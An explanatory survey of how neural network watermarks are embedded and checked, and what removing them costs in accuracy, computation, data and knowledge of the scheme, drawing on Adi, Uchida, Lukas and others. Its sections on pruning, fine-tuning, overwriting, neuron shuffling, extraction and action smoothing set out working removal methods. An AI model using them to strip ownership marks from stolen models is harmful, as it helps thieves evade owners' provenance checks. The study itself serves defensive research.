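# Attack budgets for removing neural network watermarks: utility loss, training cost, dataset access and knowledge of the scheme

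## What a model watermark is and why its removal is given a price

A model watermark is a secret message or behaviour that the owner of a neural network puts into it to recognise copies later. Owners want one because a trained network is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy, since the copier avoids both the training and the data preparation. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed the first such scheme in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, and wrote that training a very deep image classifier took several weeks on the latest graphics cards. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, cite a 2016 industry report in which data scientists spent around 80% of their time preparing and managing data.

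Watermarks are also useful to owners of open models. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models released under OpenRAIL-M licences, which must accompany every derivative. If somebody drops the licence and sells the model as a closed service, a watermark can still link the service to the original. In both cases, the watermark makes copying easier to prove, and therefore riskier, but doesn't prevent it.

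The more familiar kind of AI watermark marks the text a model produces. In August 2026 Anthropic announced one for its future Claude models, which Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, describes as imperceptible tweaks to the choice of words. By November much of Claude's text carried the signal, according to Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Such a mark helps to show where a text came from, but it usually does little to help the owner of a stolen model, because it tends to be in the code that picks each word and not in the network. Anyone who holds the network can rewrite that code and get unmarked text with no loss in quality, as Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*.

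*SEAL* (2025), a watermarking scheme for language models, separates content watermarking from model watermarking, which writes ownership information into the weights or activations. It also distinguishes both from model fingerprinting, which identifies a model's family, for instance from its responses to crafted prompts. Usage is not settled, though, and the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) counts model watermarks as a kind of fingerprint.

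### How an owner marks a model and checks a copy

An owner can check a black-box watermark just by sending inputs to the suspect model and reading its answers. To check a white-box watermark, the owner must read the model's weights or internal activations. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) relay a suggestion that the owner use both in a dispute, first gathering evidence by querying the suspect service and then gaining access to the weights through law enforcement. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (2026) discusses a third, "box-free" kind for models that generate images, which an owner can check from the model's ordinary outputs.

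Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, built a black-box watermark from a known security problem, the backdoor. Someone who tampers with a network's training can teach it to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs while it works normally on everything else. In this scheme, the owner plants the backdoor deliberately. Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile". These labelled images form the trigger set. During training, they added two of them to every batch of ordinary pictures. Large networks can memorise these extra images and labels because they have more parameters than their task requires.

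The watermark barely changed the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the marked network classified 93.81% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 93.42% for an unmarked one. The marked network gave the chosen label for all 100 trigger images, and the unmarked one did so for 7. On ImageNet, a far larger set with a thousand classes, the marked network scored 100% on the trigger images and the unmarked one scored 0%.

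Because the labels are random, an unrelated ten-class model should match each one only about one time in ten, so matching all hundred is no coincidence. A fraud could still query somebody else's model, write down its answers and present them as a trigger set. To prevent this, the scheme has the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels in advance. The commitment reveals nothing about its contents, and the owner cannot change them afterwards.

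Uchida and colleagues wrote their message into the weights. Their white-box scheme uses one convolutional layer, which consists of L filters, each a block of S × S × D numbers. To read the message, the owner first averages the L filters into one. Without this step an attacker could scramble the message by shuffling the filters, which has no effect on the model's output as long as the next layer follows the new order. The owner then flattens the average filter into a list w of M = S × S × D numbers and multiplies it by a secret matrix X, which has one row for each of the T bits of the message. The sign of each product gives one bit:

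b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and b_j = 0 otherwise.

To write the message, the owner adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ E_R(w), where
E_R(w) = −Σ_j [ b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j) ] and y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji w_i).

Here E₀ is the ordinary training loss, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the added term (0.01 in the experiments). E_R is small when every product lies well on the correct side of zero. The matrix X stays fixed while training adjusts the weights until they encode the message.

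Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a layer whose average filter has 576 numbers. The marked network had a test error of 7.97% on CIFAR-10, against 8.04% without the mark. They argue that a large network has many weight settings that perform about equally well, and that the added term only steers training towards one that also contains the message. Embedding the same message after training did more harm. At first, 53.1% of the bits read from the trained network were wrong, which is about chance level. When they adjusted its weights until every bit was correct, without regard for the original task, the test error rose from 8.04% to 10.57%.

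Each check measures watermark accuracy, which is the share of trigger labels in one scheme and of message bits in the other that match. The owner must decide how high this accuracy has to be before a model counts as a copy. Many of the early papers gave no method for choosing this decision threshold, so Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured it in *SoK*, a systematic survey of watermark robustness. They tested 100 random keys per scheme on unmarked models (30 for CIFAR-10, 20 for ImageNet) and set the threshold at the accuracy an innocent model would exceed with a probability of 5%. For CIFAR-10, the threshold was about 15% for the trigger set of Adi and colleagues and 58% for the weight message of Uchida and colleagues. The second is much higher because a random guess is right for one bit in two but only one label in ten.

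The threshold affects every later claim that an attack "removed" a watermark. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned one of their marked CIFAR-10 models on a different image dataset, and 72% of the trigger labels survived. Their formal check allows the suspect model to miss only a small fraction ε of the trigger set. If ε is close to the model's ordinary error rate of about 6%, the model fails that check and the mark counts as removed. Under the threshold used by Lukas and colleagues, the mark is clearly still there. A court might well find a 5% risk of accusing an innocent model too high, but a stricter threshold also reduces how much an attacker has to erase.

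### How attackers remove watermarks

A removal attack turns the marked model into a surrogate model, which still performs its task but no longer passes the owner's check. Several families of attack start from the marked model's weights. One of these, pruning, sets some of the weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, because a network can lose many weights before its performance suffers. The attacker hopes that the watermark depends on weights the task doesn't need.

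Fine-tuning trains the model for a few more rounds without the watermark term. Some variants update only the last layer, and others update the whole network. The harsher ones first reset the last layer to random values. Uchida and colleagues considered fine-tuning the most likely attack, partly because people often fine-tune models for innocent reasons and may damage a watermark without knowing it exists.

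In overwriting, the attacker embeds a second watermark with the same scheme and a new key to garble the first. The attacker must know the scheme to do this. Unlearning targets black-box watermarks. The attacker reverse-engineers an input pattern that triggers the secret behaviour, then trains the model to respond to it normally. This pattern need not match the owner's. Qiu and colleagues compare a black-box watermark to a lock that several keys can open, because networks generalise from the trigger they saw in training to similar ones.

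Model extraction trains a new network instead of modifying the marked weights. The attacker sends many inputs to the marked model, records the answers and trains the new network on them. This often requires only the access that a paying customer has.

Structural change alters the network's architecture but keeps its output the same. Yan and colleagues do this by adding "dummy neurons", the simplest of which have outgoing weights of zero and so contribute nothing to the next layer. A white-box check designed for a layer of a certain shape then no longer fits the model. Uchida and colleagues had already listed overwriting and changes to the network's structure among the open problems of their own scheme in 2017.

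### Why "can it be removed?" is the wrong question

Every watermark can be removed. Adi and colleagues describe two attacks that always succeed. An attacker can submit a model with no backdoor and very low accuracy, for example by setting all the weights to zero, but that model has no value. An attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited access to correct labels can also train an accurate, unmarked model from scratch, but such an attacker had no need of the stolen model. No scheme can prevent either attack, though neither should worry an owner much.

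A useful definition has to exclude both cases. Adi and colleagues propose one, called persistency, that does so using the attacker's running time. Let f be the function that gives every input its correct label, and call a model ε-accurate if it errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The attacker is an algorithm A that receives the marked model and may query f. Persistency requires that if A produces an ε-accurate model without the backdoor within time t, it would also produce an ε-accurate model within time t starting from any other model N.

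(The published wording asks that the attacker's model be accurate "on b", the backdoor, which a reader could take to mean that the backdoor survives. The proof later in the paper settles the matter: the trigger inputs receive their correct labels, so the mark is gone.)

The words "any other model" matter because N could be a network of random numbers. If A makes an accurate model even out of that, then the stolen network contributed nothing, and A is just a training procedure. Adi and colleagues use this to argue by contradiction that the watermark is unremovable, in the sense of a formal game between owner and attacker. They assume that nobody can train an accurate model within time t. If some attacker could remove the mark within t, then by persistency the same attacker could turn a network of random numbers into an accurate model within t, which contradicts the assumption.

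The argument is sound, but it assumes persistency. Whether a real trigger set has this property must be tested by experiment, and the paper's experiments consist mostly of fine-tuning. The definition is also all or nothing. An attack that takes half as long as training and works only because it starts from the stolen model breaks persistency just as a one-minute attack does, although the one-minute attack is a much greater threat to the owner.

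Adi and colleagues' definition limits the attacker's time, but they note that it could instead allow unlimited computing power and limit access to the correct labels, or combine the two limits. They chose time because cryptographers usually do, and because the commitments in their scheme are secure only against attackers with limited time.

Shafieinejad and colleagues took up the alternative a year later. Their attacker spent about as much time as it takes to train a network, but removed the watermark using only public data and no correct labels. They present this as the refutation of a claim, which is a little unfair, since Adi and colleagues had only mentioned another possible definition. The result is still important because, if preparing and labelling data is most of the work, as Shafieinejad and colleagues argue, an attacker who needs no labels obtains a good part of the model's value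 even when removal takes as much computation as training.

Later theorists have limited the attacker in other ways. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines watermarks against attackers limited by the size of the circuit that computes the attack. Christ and colleagues, who hide a mark in a model's weights for detecting generated text, limit what the attacker knows about good text. They accept that no mark can survive an attacker who knows enough to train a model independently. For an attacker who knows less, they prove that removing the mark ruins the quality of the text, under certain assumptions about the attacker's uncertainty and which weights the attacker changes. With all of these definitions, theorists fix a limit in advance and ask whether the attacker can succeed within it. Experimenters tend instead to run the attack and record the resources it used.

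### The four costs

Yan and colleagues describe an attack budget for watermark removal with four dimensions. They assume the attacker already has an illegal copy of the model and full access to its weights, so the budget covers removing the watermark but not stealing the model.

Utility loss is the drop in the model's performance on its ordinary task. Some loss seems inevitable when an attacker tampers with the model's weights or structure, but the attacker needs the pirated model to work in order to profit from it. Counting utility loss in the attack budget rules out the first trivial removal, which leaves the model useless.

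Training cost is the computation needed to remove the watermark. The natural baseline is training the same model from scratch, because an attacker who needs about that much computation gains little by stealing the model. Yan and colleagues expect attackers to avoid training altogether where they can, because training industrial-scale models requires expensive graphics cards. This dimension and the next together address the second trivial removal.

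Dataset access refers to the real data that an attack uses. Model owners usually keep their training data private, and even public data from the same field takes work to find and prepare. An attacker would ideally use no real data.

Watermark knowledge is what the attacker must know about how the owner embeds and reads the watermark. Yan and colleagues argue that an attack should not require this knowledge, because usually only the owner has it until a dispute begins.

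The list is a convention, and other researchers choose different dimensions. Qiu and colleagues keep the first three but replace watermark knowledge with access permissions, meaning whether the attacker needs the weights or only the right to send queries. That distinction is useful for comparing extraction with attacks on the weights, but it would not help Yan and colleagues, who assume that the attacker has the weights.

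Watermark designers now often defend their schemes in these terms. *ArmSSL* (2026), which presents a watermark for image encoders, reports that an attacker removed the mark on two tasks that differ strongly from the encoder's training data, but accuracy fell by 20%. The paper counts this as a success for the defence because the attack spoils the model for a thief who wants high performance. That is reasonable, but it assumes that a thief would not accept such a loss, and some would.

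### A common test for schemes and attacks

By 2021 researchers had published many watermarking schemes they called robust, but had tested most of them in isolation, against a few attacks they chose themselves. Lukas and colleagues built a benchmark to compare the schemes and attacks under the same conditions. A shorter version of their study appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

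They implemented eleven schemes in four categories. Four, including the trigger set of Adi and colleagues, teach the network a secret behaviour that the owner can design without looking at the network. Three more derive their trigger inputs from the trained network itself. Another three, including that of Uchida and colleagues, write the watermark into the weights or activations. The last, DAWN, falsifies a small proportion of the answers that a deployed model returns to users.

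Against these they surveyed 29 methods of attack. Some were known removal attacks, some were established techniques that nobody had yet tried against watermarks, and a few were new. Lukas and colleagues sorted them by what the attacker does:

| Category | What the attacker does | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input preprocessing | Alters each input before it reaches the model, and leaves the model as it is | 7 | Blurring, added noise, JPEG compression |
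| Model modification | Changes the weights of the marked model | 15 | Pruning, fine-tuning, overwriting, unlearning |
| Model extraction | Trains another model on the marked model's answers | 7 | Retraining from scratch, distillation, transfer learning |

The experiments used a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both common choices at the time. For attacks that modify the model, the attacker received a third of the training data and the owner received the rest. Extraction attacks need more data, so both sides could use the whole training set. Lukas and colleagues also recorded the kind of data each attack requires: data from the same source as the model's training data with up to a third of it labelled, unlabelled data from that source, or labelled data from elsewhere. They capped the labels because an attacker with plenty of them could train a model and would have no reason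 to steal one.

In their benchmark, Lukas and colleagues counted an attack as successful, or effective, if it pushed watermark accuracy below the decision threshold and lowered test accuracy by at most five percentage points. Because thresholds differ between schemes, they rescaled the watermark accuracies so that the threshold is always 0.5. They assessed efficiency separately, setting no limit on computation but measuring each attack's running time as a share of the time needed to train an unmarked model from scratch. They classed attacks as fast below 25%, medium up to 75% and slow above that.

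Badly chosen settings can make a watermarking scheme or an attack look weak, so the benchmark treats the choice of settings as a game between the model's owner and an attacker. The attacker's payoff is the surrogate model's test accuracy if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails. The owner picks the settings that minimize the payoff of the best available attack, and the attacker picks the best response. A scheme that loses under these rules does so because of its design rather than careless tuning. The attacker knows the network's architecture in every comparison and, in the main one, also knows which scheme the owner chose but not its settings.

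The benchmark is dated in some respects, since it covers only image classifiers and schemes from 2017 to 2021, but it still influences newer work. *DeepTracer* (2025), which presents a scheme for tracing stolen models, tests the scheme against fine-tuning, following Adi and colleagues, pruning, following Uchida and colleagues, and quantisation (rounding weights to fewer digits), following Lukas and colleagues. It reports robustness only while the attacked model remains usable.

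## Utility loss: how much model quality the attacker gives up

For an image classifier, utility loss is the difference between two test accuracies. Let acc(M, D) be the share of images in a test set D that a model M labels correctly. If M̂ is the marked model and M_S is the surrogate, the loss is

L_steal = acc(M̂, D) − acc(M_S, D).

Lukas and colleagues call this the stealing loss. They measure it relative to the marked model because that is what the attacker holds. The embedding loss is the accuracy the owner gave up to embed the watermark. In their benchmark it was about one percentage point for most schemes, but more than three points for DeepSigns on ImageNet.

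An attack can leave model quality intact, as with the dummy neurons of Yan and colleagues, which leave every output unchanged. Fine-tuning sometimes even improves the model. *ArmSSL* describes a watermarked encoder that reached 66% accuracy on photographs of house numbers when only a new classifier was trained on top of it. Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy to 96%, but the watermark survived.

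Other tasks need other measures. For image generators, researchers often use the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through a standard image-recognition network, summarise the features of each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and compute

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where r stands for real and g for generated. A lower FID is better, so utility loss is a rise. For models that write image captions, a common measure is BLEU-1, the share of words in the caption that also occur in captions written by people, with a penalty for captions that are too short. Here utility loss is a fall. BLEU-1 ignores word order, so an attack that scrambled the captions could leave the score intact.

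These units, such as points of accuracy and points of FID, don't convert into one another, so comparisons of utility loss only make sense within a task.

### Why the loss needs a removal criterion

Utility loss is meaningful only relative to a defined standard for successful watermark removal. An attacker who copies the marked model without changing it loses no utility but leaves the watermark intact.

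That decision can change the results greatly. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, applied eleven schemes to five image datasets, producing 55 marked models to attack. They disregarded any surrogate whose accuracy fell by more than five points. They found no single defensible threshold for the watermark, so they reported results for several. Their ordinary fine-tuning attack defeated the watermarks in 19 of the 55 models if an owner could prove theft with 10% of the trigger labels, and in 36 if the owner needed 80%.

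The limit on accuracy matters just as much. Lee and colleagues trained new networks on the answers of the marked ones. Many of the new networks with a hundred or more classes kept few of the trigger labels, but their accuracy also collapsed, so most of them did not count as successful thefts.

The success rule of Lukas and colleagues sets both limits, also with five points for accuracy. This five-point limit is a convention, and its effect depends on the model's original accuracy. The benchmark's unmarked CIFAR-10 model had 94.2% accuracy, so losing five points would nearly double its errors. The ImageNet model had 75.5%, so the same loss would increase its errors by only about a fifth.

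### Where the decision threshold comes from

Lukas and colleagues counted how many of 100 bits or labels unmarked models matched by accident. They fitted a normal distribution to these counts to find the value that an unmarked model would exceed 5% of the time.

For two of the schemes, a normal approximation gives nearly the same threshold as the measured one. On CIFAR-10, an innocent model should match about 10 of the 100 random labels in the trigger set of Adi and colleagues, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The upper 5% point of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which is 14.9 labels here, and the measured threshold is 15.04%. For the 100-bit weight message of Uchida and colleagues, the mean is 50 matching bits and the standard deviation is 5, so the calculated threshold is 58.2 bits, and the measured one is 57.98%.

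Other schemes have no such shortcut. In Frontier Stitching, the owner trains the network to correctly label images that were slightly altered to fool it. An innocent developer might also train a model to resist altered images, for different reasons, and that model could then pass the owner's check. The threshold therefore depends on which innocent models the owner considers. Lukas and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 53% for this scheme on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet, where they used publicly available models with various architectures.

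The normal distribution also fits badly when accidental matches are rare. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the threshold for the trigger set of Adi and colleagues is 0.66%. One match out of 100 is 1%, so an attacker has to erase all 100 labels. But an unrelated model that has a one in a thousand chance of matching each label will match at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is nearly twice the intended false accusation rate of 5%. To stay within 5%, the owner would have to require at least two matches, and the attacker could then leave one label in place.

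### Putting schemes on one scale

To give every scheme the same threshold, Lukas and colleagues rescale the watermark accuracy x with the function

S(x; θ) = max(0, (1 − θ′)/(1 − θ) · x + (θ′ − θ)/(1 − θ)),

where θ is the scheme's own threshold and θ′ = 0.5 is the common one. The function is a straight line that takes θ to 0.5 and a perfect watermark accuracy of 1 to 1. The maximum only prevents negative values.

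For the trigger set of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, θ = 0.1504, so the slope is 0.5/0.8496 ≈ 0.589 and the constant is 0.3496/0.8496 ≈ 0.411. If 30% of the trigger labels survive an attack, the rescaled value is 0.589 × 0.30 + 0.411 ≈ 0.59, which is above 0.5, so the model still carries the watermark. If only 10% survive, the value is 0.589 × 0.10 + 0.411 ≈ 0.47, which is below 0.5, so the attack has removed the watermark.

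A rescaled value of 0.47 means that nothing is left of the watermark to erase, even though it is close to the threshold. It corresponds to matching 10% of the labels, which is exactly what a model without the watermark would score. Even a model that matched none of the labels would get 0.41. For the weight message of Uchida and colleagues, pure chance gives about 0.40. The scale reliably shows which side of the threshold a model is on, but how far below the threshold it falls has little meaning.

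### What removal cost in the benchmark

Lukas and colleagues were able to remove the watermarks of all eleven schemes. On CIFAR-10, they found an attack on every scheme that lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The losses were larger on ImageNet. Removing a watermark by Jia and colleagues, which trains the network to represent trigger images much as it represents ordinary ones, lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any of the others lowered it by at most two. Lukas and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is harder for attackers because the model and the task are more complex and because attacks reduce the model's accuracy more.

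By this measure, the attacker often loses no more model quality than the owner lost by embedding the watermark. However, these losses are for the best attack on each scheme, chosen by an attacker who knows which scheme the owner used, and no single attack achieved all of them. A low utility loss can also mean that the attacker used more data or computation instead, as in the extraction attacks.

Average accuracy can also hide serious damage. Lukas and colleagues noticed that embedding a watermark sometimes made the network stop recognising an entire class. This happened with the scheme of Jia and colleagues and with another called Content, both of which stamp a small pattern on images from one class and label them as a different class. One of the ImageNet experiments labelled stamped images of tiger sharks as stingrays. A network that no longer recognises any tiger sharks loses only about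 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy, because they are one class in a thousand.

They report this problem for embedding, not removal, but the arithmetic is the same. Under a five-point limit on accuracy loss, an attack on an ImageNet model could wipe out some fifty classes and still count as a success. On CIFAR-10 it could not wipe out even one, because each class makes up a tenth of the test set. Lukas and colleagues recommend checking the accuracy of each class separately. This also matters to a buyer of the stolen model, who may need the lost classes.

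### Pruning: an attack paid for in accuracy

Pruning requires no training, no data and no knowledge of the watermark. The attacker gives up almost nothing except model quality, and controls how much is lost by choosing how many weights to remove.

Lee and colleagues removed between 5% and 80% of the weights and kept the best result that stayed within the five-point limit. Only 7 of their 55 models kept fewer than 80% of the trigger labels, and two were vulnerable if 40% is enough for a proof. The test was fairly mild because they pruned only the fully connected layers, not the convolutional ones.

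*ArmSSL* has more recent figures, for much heavier pruning. To check for the watermark, the model's owner sends the suspect model pairs of images that are identical except for a hidden trigger in one, then runs a statistical test on how far the model's confidence shifts between the two. A p-value below 0.05 means the watermark is present. The figures below are for an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, which the attacker has adapted to two tasks. Before pruning, its accuracy was 86.6% on CIFAR-10 itself and 76.4% on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs.

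| Weights removed | CIFAR-10 accuracy | p-value | GTSRB accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.6% | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ | 76.2% | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| 40% | 84.1% | 1 × 10⁻²² | 74.0% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 75% | 83.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 70.7% | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 85% | 81.3% | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 65.6% | 0.0098 |
| 99% | 10.7% | 1.00 | 12.4% | 1.00 |

Pruning 85% of the weights lowers accuracy by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 points on traffic signs, and the owner can still prove the theft in both cases. Pruning 99% removes the watermark, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to chance. *ArmSSL* attributes this to an overlap between the neurons that respond to watermarked images and those that respond to ordinary ones, so pruning cannot easily destroy one response without damaging the other.

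The experiment tests no pruning levels between 85% and 99%, and the watermark must disappear somewhere in that range. On traffic signs, the p-value has already risen to 0.0098 at 85%, so slightly heavier pruning might be enough to remove it. The actual utility loss there could be about a dozen points rather than the 64 in the last row.

An attack can also reduce accuracy substantially without removing the watermark. In another *ArmSSL* experiment, the attacker tried to overwrite the watermark in an encoder pre-trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 55.4% on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.3 points on STL-10, a similar dataset. The watermark survived on both, so neither drop measures how much accuracy an attacker must give up to remove it.

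### Loss as a curve

Most attacks have a setting that controls their strength, such as the share of weights pruned or the number of fine-tuning rounds. A single figure for utility loss describes only one value of that setting. It is more informative to vary the setting and plot the model's remaining quality against how much of the watermark remains. Readers can then apply their own limit.

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for models that control robots. These models turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, and they start each short sequence of movements from random noise. The owner replaces some of this noise with noise generated from a secret key. The keyed noise has the same statistical distribution as the original, so the movements look ordinary, but someone with the key can work backwards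 from the movements and test whether the key was used. Utility here is the share of tasks the robot completes.

For the removal test, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the model's weights and the owner's checking procedure, which is far more than they expect a real thief to have. The attacker fine-tunes the model to minimise a sum of three terms:

λ₁ · (score for the owner's key) + λ₂ · (change in the robot's actions)² + λ₃ · (change in the weights)².

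The attacker can increase λ₂ to preserve the robot's task performance or decrease it to concentrate on removing the watermark. Varying λ₂ produces a curve that can be plotted with task success on the horizontal axis and watermark detection on the vertical axis. A successful removal would appear in the lower right corner, where the robot still works and the owner does not detect the watermark.

The attack was tested on two models, π0.5 and LingBot-VA, using one-armed and two-armed robot tasks. No attack on π0.5 removed the watermark while preserving task success. On the one-armed tasks, the strongest attack reduced π0.5's success rate to zero, yet the owner could still detect the watermark almost every time. LingBot-VA lost its watermark signal on the one-armed tasks only after task success had dropped to 44% or less.

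The attack on the two-armed LingBot-VA is the borderline case, because its success depends on what the owner wants to prove and how well the thief needs the robot to perform. The owner could still detect that the model was a copy, with a score of 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an owner who gives every customer a different key may also want to know which customer leaked the model, and the rate at which the owner could pick the right key out of 33 fell from 0.999 to 0.570. Task success fell from 82% to 66%. That 16-point loss would fail the benchmark's five-point rule, but a thief might well accept it to avoid being identified.

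These curves come from a few settings of one attack, fine-tuning, and a better attack could reach points that it missed. Liu and colleagues found one that leaves the weights unchanged and only smooths the motor commands, or adds small random jitter to them, before they reach the robot. Against the one-armed π0.5, the strongest versions left task success near 95%, compared with 96% without any attack. The owner then recognised the model less than 20% of the time, even after watching 64 episodes, at a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker therefore evaded most detection while losing about one point of task success, a combination that fine-tuning had not appeared to reach. The same kind of interference failed against both versions of LingBot-VA.

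### A proof that removal must cost quality

Experiments can only measure the quality lost to the attacks they test, but a proof could show that every attack of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, must substantially reduce model quality. Christ and colleagues offer such a proof for language models whose weights are public.

The last layer of a language model has one adjustable number, a bias, for each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. A higher bias makes the token more likely. To embed the watermark, the owner adds to every bias a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and keeps the list of these numbers, Δ, as the secret key.

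To check a suspect model for the watermark, an owner with access to its weights subtracts the original biases from the suspect ones, multiplies the differences by Δ entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is large if the watermark is there and close to zero for an unrelated model. An owner with access only to the model's text adds up the entries of Δ for all the different tokens in it. This total tends to be high for a marked model, because it produces tokens with positive entries more often.

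The proof for the weight check depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Christ and colleagues assume that an attacker who sees the marked biases has only a vague idea of the originals: as far as the attacker can tell, they are normally distributed around the marked values with standard deviation ε. They measure the loss of quality as the distance between the attacker's biases and the originals. Under these assumptions, the attacker has a negligible chance of removing the watermark while staying within a distance of

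εn / √(log n)

from the original. The owner, by comparison, moved the biases by only about ε√n to embed it.

The reason is geometric. The original and the marked model can be treated as two points in a space with n dimensions. Roughly speaking, a flat boundary separates them, and the attacker has to cross it. The shortest path leads straight towards the original, but the attacker doesn't know where that is. In a space with many dimensions, a random step makes very little progress in any particular direction, so the attacker has to go a very long way to reach the other side. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the attacker's change has to be about 70 times as large as the owner's, ignoring constant factors.

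Both assumptions can fail. If the owner has ever published an unmarked version of the model, the attacker can copy the old biases back. Distance is also only a stand-in for quality, and a large distance doesn't always mean a bad model. For example, an attacker could add the same large number to every bias, which would move the model far from the original and make the weight check fail. The text would stay the same, because only the differences between biases affect which token comes next. An owner could undo this trick by subtracting the average first, and it has no effect on the text check.

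A further theorem covers detection from text when the attacker changes only the biases of the last layer. The owner will almost certainly recognise text from the attacker's model unless the text is of poor quality, contains too few different tokens, or came from a model that rarely had several plausible tokens to choose from. The theorem does not cover fine-tuning, pruning or most of the other attacks in the benchmark, which change weights throughout the network and are the attacks a thief would be most likely to try. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who succeeded with wider changes could use the resulting model to learn which biases to change, but they leave a formal version of this argument to future work.

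Their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test it very hard. They marked two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and had another language model grade the resulting text out of 100. The attacker added more random noise to the biases. When this noise was twice as strong as the owner's, with ε = 1, the quality score dropped to zero, and the owner still detected at least half of the texts. Unmarked text scored only about 60, so these models had less quality to lose than a good one would. Adding random noise is also about the least sophisticated attack available.

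The guarantee requires longer texts than those in the experiments. For ε = 0.3, Christ and colleagues calculate that it becomes meaningful only at around 125 distinct tokens. Their texts were up to 300 tokens long, and the vast majority had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

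## Training cost: how removal compares with training a new model

Lukas and colleagues report an attack's running time as a fraction of the time needed to train a model from scratch on the same hardware. They don't use hours because the same attack takes longer on an old graphics card than on a new one, and longer for a large model than for a small one. A faster card shortens both times, so the fraction stays roughly the same. Because the fraction can vary between datasets, they classify attacks by the result on ImageNet, the larger of their two datasets, as fast (below 25%), medium (up to 75%) or slow (above 75%).

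The ratio also shows how much computation the thief saves by stealing. At 95%, the thief saves only 5% and still risks a lawsuit if some of the watermark survives. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, build this into their assumptions about the attacker. They aim to make removal expensive enough that a thief would rather pay for a licence, without trying to make it impossible.

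A removal attack that takes nearly 100% of the training needed for a new model is pointless only for someone who already has labelled data. A thief without labelled data could still benefit from an attack that needs no labels, such as that of Shafieinejad and colleagues.

### Runtimes and prices in the benchmark

Lukas and colleagues measured every running time on a single Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics card. Training an unmarked model took one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. At a rental price of $0.43 an hour, the ImageNet model cost $43 to train.

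On both datasets, model extraction took much longer than modifying the marked model. This is expected because modification starts from weights that already work, while most extraction attacks train another network from random weights. Knockoff Nets, which queries the marked model with images from a different source, was the slowest attack. It needs a larger set of images than ordinary extraction and took considerably longer.

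Transfer learning was the exception among the extraction attacks. The attacker downloads a network already trained for another task and continues training it on the marked model's outputs. On ImageNet this took 23 hours and cost about $10, just inside the fast class. On CIFAR-10 it took about 40% of the training time, which would be medium. It removed almost all of the watermarks in the benchmark.

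The 23 hours don't include training the downloaded network. Lukas and colleagues argue that this is fair because many such networks are free. But an honest developer could start from the same free network and would probably also need less than 100 hours, in which case the thief would save less computation than the ratio suggests.

These measurements don't cover input preprocessing. An attacker who blurs or compresses every image before it reaches the model does no training, but adds a little computation to every query for as long as the pirated service runs.

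No single attack was the fastest against every scheme. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could remove DeepSigns, Blackmarks and the trigger set of Adi and colleagues in negligible time. Adi and colleagues had defined robustness by the attacker's running time, so this result counts against their scheme by their own measure. On ImageNet, the schemes that write a message into the weights or activations were the quickest to remove. The scheme of Jia and colleagues and one called Unrelated, which uses trigger images from a different domain, took the longest to remove on both datasets.

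DeepSigns embeds its message in the activations of a hidden layer. An attacker can remove the watermark with hardly any computation by shuffling the neurons of that layer, which doesn't change the model's output but makes the owner's check read the activations in the wrong order. However, the attacker has to know or guess that shuffling will work.

Embedding a watermark also took the owner little time. On CIFAR-10, it took up to about 20% of the training time, and on ImageNet the slowest scheme needed about 1.6%, or a little over an hour and a half. Transfer learning took the ImageNet attacker over ten times as long as embedding took the owner, but that was still only 23 hours on one graphics card, which is too short to be much of a defence.

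### Whether the price deters anyone

Yan and colleagues expect attackers to avoid training where they can because it requires expensive hardware. But Lukas and colleagues call the price of computation "almost insignificant" and doubt that it would deter a motivated attacker. They criticise earlier papers for claiming robustness only against attackers with limited computing power, and add that more efficient code than theirs would lower the price further.

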